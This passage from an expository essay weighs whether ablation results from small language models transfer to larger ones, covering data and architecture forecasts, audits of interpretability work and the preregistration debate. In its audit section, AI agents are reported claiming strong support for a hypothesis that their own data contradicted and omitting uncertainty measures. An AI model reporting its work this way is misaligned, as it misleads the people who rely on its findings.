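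Predicting the single best number of repetitions was less reliable. When extrapolated to 520 million parameters, a related formula predicted that 4 repetitions would be best for the scientific and mathematical text, but 8 was better. Testing a shortlist takes more compute because it requires training several large models, but Wang and Kanamori estimate that their procedure would still have used about a third of the compute needed to test all seven repetition counts at 520 million parameters.

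### Architectures and optimisers

Forecasts about a model's design have a more mixed record. The main recent test is *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In the title, "transfer" mostly means that a published improvement reappears in a controlled comparison. Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that most improvements to the transformer did not reappear in such comparisons, and the 2026 paper found the same for later ones. Of 19 changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, only two produced a statistically significant improvement in its average score on twelve benchmarks after correction for the number of tests.

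The researchers then tried twelve of the changes at 3 billion parameters, which does test whether results from small models transfer to larger ones. Nine runs finished, with seven changes helping and two hurting, as each had at the smaller size. The other three changes failed because training became unstable. They included HybridNorm, which had been one of the two clear successes at the smaller size but failed here with all three random seeds. So of the eight changes that had looked at least slightly promising, seven still helped, and HybridNorm made the model untrainable with the shared settings.

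The seven changes ranked differently at the larger size. The other clear success, Softpick, fell from first to sixth. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27, although the scores they list give −0.43. With only seven items and mostly one run of each, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. All seven changes were compared with the same single run of the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model, so their agreement in direction doesn't amount to seven independent successes. If that run scored unusually low by chance, all seven would look better than they are. Still, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points, and repeated runs at the smaller size had varied by only about 0.2, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

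Loss was a poor guide to the effects of some of these changes. One replacement for the usual attention formula raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. Loss can be more informative than accuracy for comparing datasets on the same model, but when the architecture changes, a model can fail seriously with little increase in loss.

Comparisons of optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, show how much results depend on tuning the large run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the standard choice. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Earlier papers had often claimed a twofold speedup, partly because they compared against a badly tuned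 AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. When they adjusted the learning rate and another setting by rule as the model grew, three of the newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished. The disagreement isn't fully resolved, partly because the figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the text usually considered optimal for their size. But an advantage found in a small model can evidently disappear in a large one because the large model's settings were wrong.

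Newer protocols combine several of these precautions. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for testing architectures. Researchers first compare a new design with a standard one at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fit a curve to each design's results. They then train both at 1 billion parameters to see whether the gain lasts. The platform counts only finished runs because rankings can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls, as Wen and colleagues saw with optimisers. For datasets, by contrast, *DataDecide* found that unfinished runs were as informative as finished runs that had used the same compute.

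### What carries over to component ablations

In *DataDecide*, the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better large model in about 80% of comparisons. This is the kind of track record that the probability formula requires and that component ablations lack. The researchers could calculate it because they compared many datasets and trained large models on all of them, including those that had done worse at small scale.

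These forecasts are also narrower than claims about a model's internal workings. Loss on a given text can be computed the same way for a model of any size, but a head in GPT-2 Small has no labelled counterpart in a larger model. A training ablation is used to predict only how well the finished model will perform. Two models can get the same benefit from a dataset through different internal mechanisms, which would invalidate a claim about a circuit but not a forecast of the score. An 80% success rate for datasets is therefore no reason to expect 80% for attention heads. That rate may not hold for datasets used to train frontier models either, because most of the large models in these tests had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

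Some of the lessons apply to component ablations, including that identical treatment doesn't always make a comparison fair. Ablating five heads in every model is like training on every dataset at one learning rate, and it made copying in GPT-2 Medium look far less dependent on attention heads than it is. Component ablations have no equivalent of the low learning rate.

Repeated runs and tests at several sizes are as useful for component ablations as for training ablations. The results on architectures and repetition counts also suggest using the small model to make a shortlist. A researcher could take the three or four kinds of head with the largest effects in GPT-2 Small and test them all in a larger model, instead of predicting that the most important head will have the most important counterpart.

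## What confirmation does a preliminary ablation need?

A researcher can check more thoroughly that the effects of GPT-2 Small's heads are real before looking for counterparts of those heads in a larger model. These checks make the claim about GPT-2 Small more certain, but only tests in other models can show whether it is true of them too.

The table lists eight kinds of confirmation, starting with those closest to the original experiment.

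| Confirmation | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New data, same model | The result came from quirks of the first prompts | The replacement value may have done the damage |
| Another kind of ablation | The replacement value did the damage | The component may matter without doing the job the researcher has in mind |
| Patching, steering or a sufficiency test | The result is peculiar to ablation | This training run may be unusual |
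| Other random seeds | This training run was unusual | The result may hold only at this size |
| Several sizes in one family | The result holds only at one size | The cause may be the family's data or design |
| Other families | The cause is one family's data or design | The target may differ from every model tested |
| The target model | The finding doesn't transfer | The researchers may have made a mistake |
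| An independent team | The first team made a mistake or an undisclosed choice | Both teams may rely on the same flawed method |

The order is flexible. If the claim concerns one large model with public weights, a researcher can go straight from the small model to that one and skip the other families. An independent team can check the work at any stage, preferably early, because a coding error like the one Huang found would undermine all later results that depend on it.

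### Checks in the same model

New prompts are most useful when they differ from the old ones in ways that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. A hundred more prompts from the same template show only that the first hundred were typical of the template. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 language model design, repeated 102 experimental conditions on a second collection of text. One pattern, involving line breaks, was specific to the first collection, which came from Wikipedia.

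Changing the kind of ablation is nearly as easy, but the results need more careful interpretation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a sequence of tokens in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran separate searches with tokens from each of four frequency bands and with a mixture. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits.

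The circuits for rarer and more common tokens contained different connections, which could mean that the models copied them in different ways. But connections that appeared in only one frequency band's circuit gave the other bands 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave their own. The remaining advantage for a connection's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy under resample ablation, at most 1.2 points under zero ablation, and not statistically significant under mean ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage was probably a product of resampling.

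The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Zero ablation had almost stopped the three largest models from copying, which left little room for any advantage. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than before but also more variable. In discussing a second task, Makou and colleagues themselves point out that two ablations don't disagree merely because one gives a significant result and the other doesn't. Showing that they disagree requires testing the difference between the two estimates.

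A different method is a stronger check if it has different weaknesses. Besides patching, options include steering, which adds a signal to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and a sufficiency test, which keeps the chosen components and ablates everything else. Makou and colleagues repeated their search with a second method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. The circuits it found shared only 28% to 60% of their connections with the original ones, but it also found no consistent advantage for a connection's own band.

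Sufficiency tests can be far too lenient. Many keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, including connections outside the claimed circuit, so a circuit may pass because of those extra connections. When Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions, keeping the extra ones raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

A finding of no difference also needs a positive control, a case where the researcher knows a difference exists. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search detected the difference in all six.

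### Other seeds, sizes and families

Most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single training checkpoint, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the importance of studying training. This can miss differences between training seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how Pythia-14M identifies which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. Models trained from different seeds improved at this task in very similar ways, but the layer containing the most important heads varied. A researcher who looked for those heads only in the original layer could have reported a failed replication, even though the new model had learned the same skill.

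Few developers release several seeds of a model, so this check is often impossible for the model a researcher most wants to study. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers can still use families such as Pythia, and that a single study doesn't need to test every way two models might correspond.

For sizes, Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* proposes a test on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The researcher searches each model separately and matches components by role and relative depth instead of by head number. The score is

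overlap = parts of the larger circuit that match a part of the smaller one ÷ all parts of the larger circuit

Mechanistic Validity takes a score above 70% to indicate a circuit that doesn't depend on model size, a score of 40% to 70% to indicate a shared core, and a score below 30% to indicate a circuit specific to one size. Another criterion is whether the matched components perform about equally well in each model.

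Matching by role is sensible, but the thresholds look arbitrary. If a larger model had a counterpart for each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit and used 34 more, its score would be 26/60, or 43%, even though every part of the small circuit transferred. Broad roles can also match by chance, so the score needs a comparison with randomly chosen components.

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism either. When Makou and colleagues searched Pythia-1.4B repeatedly with tokens of the same frequency, pairs of circuits shared an average of 38% of their connections. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one search did about as well on another search's test data as on its own. Connections are a finer unit than roles, so the 38% can't be compared directly with the proposed thresholds. Still, these results suggest testing whether matched parts have the same effect before counting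 them.

### Why test three or more sizes?

Adding one larger model to a study of GPT-2 Small gives two points, which will show a rise or a fall even if the results differ only by chance. With three sizes, chance alone produces a steady rise or fall one time in three. With four it does so one time in 12, and with five one time in 60.

Testing more sizes also reveals when an effect doesn't change steadily with size. For example, the combined effect of Gao and Gao's "brake" heads in Qwen3 peaked at 4 billion parameters and was smaller at 8 billion. The five strongest induction heads matter much less in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small, but Wang found almost no further change in GPT-2 Large. Someone who had seen only the first two sizes might have expected another sharp drop.

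A better design also includes several seeds at each size, so the researcher can compare differences between sizes with differences between runs of the same size.

Analyzing models of different sizes together can create a false pattern. Across Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits, those that used a larger share of their model's connections also tended to have a larger share of their own connections appear in all five conditions (ρ = 0.96), but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01.

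The pooled correlation came from differences between the models. Circuits in Pythia-70M used about 31% of the available connections, and 74% of a typical circuit's connections appeared in every condition. In Pythia-1.4B the figures were 3% and 27%. The small model's circuits score higher on both measures, so a line through all 75 circuits fits well even though neither measure predicts the other within a model. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole data set disappears or reverses within its groups. The paradox affected 47 of 80 comparisons between a circuit's structure and its performance.

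Model size accounted for 92.3% of the variance in measures of how the circuits functioned, and token frequency for 3.4%. A researcher who ignored size could easily mistake a difference between models for an effect of something else. Looking for the pattern within each model first, then checking whether it has the same direction in all of them, guards against this mistake. For a question about size itself, the sample is five models, however many circuits came from each.

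Even the 92.3% doesn't show that size is the cause. Pythia-70M copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on token frequency, while the other models did so at least 92.9% of the time. Makou and colleagues think this difference in ability is probably the main reason for the variation. Comparing only models that can do the task would help separate the effect of ability from that of size.

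### When the target model is closed

Outsiders can't ablate a closed model's heads, but they can still test predictions based on the proposed mechanism against the model's answers. For the Mary-and-John task, a researcher could repeat Mary's name as well as John's and see whether the model makes more mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small.

If the larger model made the same mistakes, that would be weak evidence that it has the same circuit, because other mechanisms could produce them. A mismatch would count against the claim only if the model answers directly, because a model that first writes out who did what may avoid the mistakes even if it has the circuit.

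A researcher without access to the target model can instead give its developer a finished test, with the code, matched controls and criterion for success already fixed, and ask for the result. If the developer doesn't provide one, the researcher can test the open models most like the target and should state the size of the largest one in the conclusion. Such tests could justify writing "We found this in open models of up to 8 billion parameters and predict it in larger ones", but not "Large language models do this".

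### What audits of the field have found

Rerunning the original code is the simplest form of replication, but it can miss errors in that code. Huang reran all three configurations of the head study and got exactly the same results file each time, which shows that the program is stable. However, the faulty program would presumably have repeated its wrong results just as exactly. A team that writes its own code from the published description is much more likely to find such an error.

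Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, automated some of this work. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They applied it to 30 projects on the inner workings of neural networks. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, half of which repeated known findings and half of which explored open questions. People wrote the other ten.

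More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their plans, results and conclusions were consistent. These figures overstate the problems, because a project failed a check if any of three runs of the evaluator marked it down, and the checks covered duplicated code and errors that the AI agents had later fixed. A narrower and more informative figure is that 80% of the projects (all 20 by AI agents and four of the ten by people) gave no adequate measure of uncertainty for their main results.

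A matched control helps only if the researcher takes its result into account, and some projects drew conclusions that contradicted their own data. An AI agent asked to reproduce the IOI circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent looked for the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but ablating the circuit it found did less damage than ablating random components (0.73 times as much).

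The check of whether findings generalise to other models was much too easy to pass. Bai and colleagues gave the evaluator up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one successful example was enough. They acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee transfer. None of the agents' projects failed, not even the one with the −4.2% circuit. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so the failure rates are also weak evidence about published research.

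Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (not the paper on training mentioned earlier), checked whether published papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. A patching experiment on the IOI circuit, for example, assumes that patching doesn't activate a parallel route. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as enough to establish the causal claim, and three more did so in part.

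Their second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds very little evidence, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not be expected to appear. The coders also often disagreed, so the number of papers that treated a score as proof is between 19 and 26.

Researchers may have noticed a problem even if their paper has no section on it. Lin and Liu criticise the IOI study for not addressing parallel routes, but that study discovered the backup name movers, which are one such route. It doesn't explicitly state how the backups limit its conclusions.

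Lin and Liu want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, they want the paper to test it or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. They recognise that sections written to meet these requirements could become boilerplate. For a small-model ablation, one assumption to list is that the larger model uses the same mechanism.

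### From separate tests to a mechanism

Passing many tests doesn't by itself produce an explanation. Hu and colleagues propose six principles, numbered from zero, for getting from results to a mechanism:

- **Principle 0:** Ask how far the conclusion depends on the way the researcher measured it.
- **Principle 1:** Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis to test.
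- **Principle 2:** Distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses.
- **Principle 3:** Distinguish the fact that a component matters from the job it does.
- **Principle 4:** Work out how the components depend on one another.
- **Principle 5:** Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, then reconsider whether the original unit was the right one.

Their example for Principle 4 is a brain area that mice use to plan movements, which has a left and a right half. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Neither experiment alone would have shown that each half can restore the other. Similarly, in self-repair, ablating the name movers and their backups together reveals something that separate ablations miss.

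Hu and colleagues intend the principles as questions to return to, and a single study may address only some of them. Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough. Principle 5 also carries a risk. If a claim about particular heads fails in a larger model, a researcher can retreat to a claim about a type of head, then to one about some algorithm, until the claim is too vague to fail. Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance which broader claim to fall back on and what would refute it.

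### Is full confirmation too much to ask of early work?

Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to search for circuits in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. If every small study had to pass all eight kinds of confirmation, few people outside large laboratories could publish one, and many useful first results would never appear.

The early checks take very little computing time. Huang's 500-prompt rerun took about seven minutes on one computer, and the whole DistilGPT2 study took less than a minute. Mapping which parts of GPT-2 Small can communicate took Wang 15 seconds, and the same job for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Checking someone else's work doesn't take long either. The people who evaluated projects for Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours each.

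Early studies can also make smaller claims. A paper that reports an effect in GPT-2 Small, and names that model in its title and abstract, doesn't need evidence from five model families. The objection does apply to broad claims in early work, but the simplest answer is to postpone those claims. Someone has to do the confirmation eventually, and if the first team doesn't, every later team that builds on the result risks relying on an effect that doesn't hold in other models.

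### From five heads to a larger model

Huang's five heads in GPT-2 Small are a good example for planning follow-up work. They matter more for copying than the control heads do, but we can't claim that they specialise in copying, because the evidence for that weakened in the rerun.

| Test | Result that would rule out the sentence | What the researcher may write if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts and matched controls (done) | The effect is within the range of the controls | "On these prompts, zeroing one of these heads does more damage, on average, than zeroing others in the same layers." |
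| New words, longer sequences and repeated text from real documents | The heads no longer beat the controls | "This holds for several kinds of copying in GPT-2 Small." |
| Mean and resample ablation | The effect shrinks to the level of the controls | "GPT-2 Small uses information from these heads when it copies." |
| Patching the heads' outputs from a prompt with a repetition into one without | The right word gains no more than with control heads | "These heads carry information about the repetition." |
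| Several retrained models of the same size | Most have no comparable heads | "Models of this size and design usually have a few such heads." |
| GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL | The effect is missing from any of them | "The finding holds across the GPT-2 family." |
| Three other families | The effect is missing from most of them | "We found it in most of the families we tested." |
| The target model | The chosen heads do no more damage than the controls | "The target model has such heads too." |

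If a test fails, the researcher can't use the sentence in that row but can still use the ones above it. For example, if mean ablation does no damage, the researcher can still say that zeroing the heads does. If an independent team repeated the result in any row, the wording would become "two teams found".

The researcher should repeat the search for heads in each of the other models, using the same procedure, and ablate the same share of each model's heads. Five heads in GPT-2 Small correspond to 13 in GPT-2 Medium and 25 in GPT-2 Large. The researcher should ablate each group together and compare the effect with that of ablating equally large groups from the same layers.

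Much of the damage from ablating these heads is probably general, so this plan could easily end early. The researcher should measure how much the ablation raises the loss on ordinary text. If that loss rises about as much as the loss on copying, there is little point in continuing, since almost any large transformer probably has some early heads that matter for everything.

DistilGPT2 may be the better lead. Its five heads showed a clear preference for copying, but Huang did not give that model the larger rerun that weakened the result in GPT-2 Small. Doing so would take only a few minutes.

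### How sure is sure enough?

The answer depends on what someone will do with the claim. Suppose that acting on it gains b if it is true and loses c if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when P × b is greater than (1 − P) × c, which means when

P > c / (b + c)

In the earlier example, the claim had a probability of 0.43. If a follow-up experiment loses 1 unit when the claim is false and gains 20 when it is true, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the researcher should go ahead. A developer might also want to switch off a safety check because the claim suggests that the model doesn't need it. If this gains 1 unit when the claim is true and loses 20 when it is false, the threshold is about 0.95, so a probability of 0.43 is too low.

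Raising the probability from 0.43 to 0.95 takes evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Further experiments on GPT-2 Small could not provide it, because in that example even certainty about the small model would give a probability of only 0.6 for the large one. The developer would have to test the target model. The preliminary result could still justify adding a safety check that takes few resources, because an unnecessary check would do little harm.

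The decision also determines which rival explanation matters most. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that causes it to make "doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, an experiment can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting the model's output on similar sentences, but deciding whether the model is biased depends on it. Testing more sentences about male doctors wouldn't help to resolve it.

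Lee and colleagues set a different main requirement for each use of a claim about a model. A claim used to guide repairs must be falsifiable by experiment, one used to expose faulty reasoning behind correct answers must be reproducible on new kinds of input, and one used to warn of future failures must predict them. An ablation in GPT-2 Small can meet the first requirement on its own, but only tests of a larger model can show whether the repair works there.

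## Does preregistration make an ablation result stronger evidence?

When Huang first tested whether five heads in GPT-2 Small specialise in copying, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Huang then committed in advance to a single larger rerun, in which the apparent specialisation faded. Without that commitment, Huang could have tried other prompts, another comparison task or another kind of ablation until one gave a significant result, and someone reading only the finished paper would not have known.

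Preregistration makes this kind of commitment public. Before running an experiment, researchers post a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Psychologists took up the practice after a project to repeat 100 published studies replicated fewer than half of them, as Choi recounts in *Preregistration and Predictivism*.

### Hidden tries

Suppose a hypothesis is false, and each test of it has a 5% chance of coming out positive anyway. If a researcher runs k independent tests and reports only the best one, the chance of a false positive is

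1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

In an ablation study, just three kinds of replacement, two scores and four sets of prompts give researchers 24 combinations to try. The results would be correlated, since they share a model and often the same heads, so the chance of a false positive would be lower than for 24 independent tests, but it can still be large. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) describes a simulation by Simmons and colleagues of a few choices common in psychology, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to drop one of three conditions. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

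A researcher who sees that an ablation left accuracy unchanged may switch to log-probability for a good and honest reason. But if they would have stopped looking after a drop in accuracy, the hypothesis has had two chances to be supported.

### The earlier example, reworked

In the invented example used earlier, the claim about the small model (S) started with a probability of 0.3, and the ablation gave a positive result 80% of the time if S was true and 20% of the time if it was false. Four or five hidden tries of a 5% test would produce roughly that 20%. Suppose preregistration holds the researcher to one analysis and so brings the rate down to 5%. Then

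P(S|E) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.87

P(L|E) = 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.54

where L is the claim about the large model.

| False-positive rate | P(S\|E) | P(L\|E) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Preregistration makes the evidence much stronger for the claim about the small model, but less so for the claim about the large one. It doesn't raise the ceiling of 0.6, because it doesn't change how likely the large model is to resemble the small one.

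Preregistration helps much more if the registered test is on the large model. With the same 80% and 5% rates, a positive result there would raise P(L) from 0.54 to 0.95. Without any small-model experiment, it would raise P(L) from 0.285 to 0.86, still far higher than any small-model result could raise it.

These figures assume that preregistration doesn't change the test's power. It might lower it, since researchers who try several analyses also find true effects that a single analysis would miss. If power fell from 80% to 60%, P(S|E) would be 0.84 and P(L|E) would be 0.53, so most of the gain would remain.

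### The argument for preregistration

The calculation takes for granted that preregistration lowers the false-positive rate, or at least lets readers see what the rate is. Spelled out, the usual argument has four premises:

1. A positive result is strong evidence only if the test would probably have come out negative had the hypothesis been false.
2. Choices made after seeing results can make a positive result likely even when the hypothesis is false.
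3. Readers often can't detect those choices in the finished paper.
4. A preregistration lets them do so.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test "severe" if it meets the condition in premise 1. The psychologist Daniël Lakens builds on Mayo's work to argue that preregistration is meant to let others judge how severe a test was. On this view, a preregistered test can still be poor, but its weaknesses are easier to see.

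Critics have attacked every step. Much of the dispute goes back to an older question about whether evidence counts for more when a scientist has predicted it.

### Is predicting a result better than explaining it afterwards?

In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls Whewell's side predictivism. On this view, evidence supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it, meaning that the theory's author already had the evidence and built the theory to fit it.

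Evidence used to build a hypothesis can still support it, contrary to the strongest form of predictivism, which says that such "accommodated" evidence gives no support at all. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used this way "had no chance of refuting" the hypothesis. Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. The teacher built the claim from the data, yet the data support it about as well as data can. The same is true of a researcher who measures a drop of 0.50 in the logit difference and reports that the ablation caused a drop of 0.50 on those prompts.

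Choi points out that philosophers have mostly abandoned the strong view, although some advocates of preregistration write as if they held it. The weaker view is that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters. Maher (1988) illustrates this with coin tosses in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down 100 results beforehand, also ending in heads, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now assert the same sequence on the same evidence, but most people would bet on heads only in the second case. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who thought only one person in a billion could reliably predict coin tosses should conclude that this person can.

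Maher finds the same reasoning in chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 arranged 62 elements and predicted three unknown ones. After chemists found two of the three, they became much more confident in the prediction of the third. The discoveries had improved their opinion of Mendeleyev's method, even though two more elements added little to the data.

In Marc Lange's variation on the coin example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. People then trust a forecast of the next toss almost equally whether the forecaster predicted the sequence or merely saw it, because the pattern itself gives a reason to expect more of the same. In an ablation study, a list of attention heads chosen because ablating each one happened to lower a score is like the random sequence, and it needs a fresh test. That need is weaker if there is also an algorithm that explains why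 those heads should matter and what each should do.

However, Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated. A scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, while one who is still looking for a hypothesis can adapt it to the data. Choi answers that preregistration removes much of this difference by fixing the sampling and analysis. This works against selective analysis but does little against invented data, which readers can detect only if they have the data or can repeat the experiment.

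### Does the date matter once everything is known?

Maher argues that a successful prediction is itself evidence, and that readers should include it when they assess a hypothesis. This answers a common Bayesian objection that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, and so can't depend on which came first. Maher accepts that the probability depends only on those two things, but counts the fact that the evidence was predicted as part of the evidence. That fact makes a difference only when readers are unsure how reliable the prediction method was. If they already knew that the method was perfect, or that it was no better than guessing, knowing that the prediction came first would normally add nothing.

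Hidden tries create this uncertainty because readers can't tell from a reported result how many tests the researchers ran. Suppose a paper reports one positive result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the researchers ran only that test, the result is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If they ran 20 independent tests and reported the best one, a positive result is almost certain if the hypothesis is true and 64% likely if it is false, so the ratio is only about 1.6.

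In Choi's example, a paper reports 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly, but its preregistration specified 35. The missing 15 suggest that someone may have picked the 20 from an ordinary random sequence.

Readers don't need a preregistration if they can see all the data and analyses. This is nearly possible for GPT-2 Small, which is public and quick to ablate. A sceptic can rerun a published ablation with every reasonable replacement activation, score and set of prompts, which is better than trusting a dated plan. Preregistration should therefore be more useful for experiments that few outsiders can repeat, such as those on very large or closed models.

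### Rubin's objections

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, denies that severity has to depend on how a researcher arrived at a test. Karl Popper, whom advocates of preregistration often cite, measured it as

severity = P(e | h and b) / P(e | b)

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. Nothing in this formula refers to unreported analyses. Rubin argues that other scientists can assess the published test on its merits, whatever private motives lay behind it, and that science corrects individual bias through public criticism.

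By Bayes' theorem, however, Popper's ratio is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the hypothesis. In the reworked example, the ratio is 2.1 when the false-positive rate is 20% and 2.9 when it is 5%. Unreported analyses don't affect the ratio only if readers exclude them from the background knowledge, as Rubin does, following Popper. But someone deciding whether to believe a result has no good reason to ignore that researchers often try several analyses.

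Rubin's argument about which tests to count is stronger. If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small at the 5% level and none of them matters, about seven will pass by chance. On Rubin's account, a claim about one head still has an error rate of 5%, because the tests of the other 143 heads have no logical bearing on it. This seems right for a head that the researcher had a reason to examine. But the argument doesn't justify a 5% error rate for the claim that the model has some head for the task, since any of the 144 tests could have supported that claim. It also doesn't justify that rate when someone tests the same head in ten ways and reports only the best result.

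Rubin also argues that preregistration fails even by Mayo's standard if researchers may depart from the plan. If the whole study were repeated many times, different samples would bring different surprises, and each would prompt a different reasonable change to the plan. The number of tests, k, would therefore be unknown, and nobody could calculate the error rate without it. In psychology, between 59% and 93% of preregistered studies departed from their plans at least once, depending on the review, and the average across five fields was about three-quarters.

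However, an unknown error rate is not necessarily high. If researchers report both the planned analysis and the changed one, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the change. Rubin concedes that preregistration works when people know their procedure well enough to follow the plan rigidly, as in industrial quality control. An ablation is closer to quality control than most psychology experiments are, because no participants drop out and a researcher can debug the whole program on spare prompts before preregistering.

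### What happened in other sciences

The most striking evidence comes from Registered Reports, a strict form of preregistration. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide for neuropsychologists.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 published Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers chosen at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in each paper received support in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

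To see how odd 96% is, consider what unbiased research would produce:

share of positive results = share of true hypotheses × power + share of false hypotheses × 0.05

For 96% of their results to be positive, psychologists would have to be right about 96% of the hypotheses they test, even with perfect power. With 80% power, at most 80% of results could be positive. A positive rate of 44% is what you would get if about half the hypotheses were true and power were 80%.

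This makes it very likely that bias inflates the standard literature, but it doesn't show how much of the gap Registered Reports removed. Researchers may choose the format when they expect a negative result. Unlike preregistration alone, the format also has reviewers improve the design before the experiment starts and guarantees publication, which brings out negative results that would otherwise go unpublished.

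Three other comparisons help separate these influences. Schäfer and Schwarz mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, as did Toth and colleagues. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) excluded Registered Reports and paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones from the same year that cited similar work.

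| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary only | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest when only Registered Reports are counted and disappears when only ordinary preregistered studies are counted. This suggests that guaranteed publication and early review account for most of it. However, Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effect sizes in Registered Reports (0.18) and ordinary preregistered studies (0.22), which is evidence against that explanation.

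The null result from van den Akker and colleagues is also less clear than it looks. They counted results for the registered hypotheses in preregistered papers, but nearly every statistical result in the others, including minor ones that the researchers may not have cared about. This probably lowered the figure for the papers without preregistration and could have hidden a real difference. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116), and more of them calculated in advance how many participants they needed (55% against 23%), but this may be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

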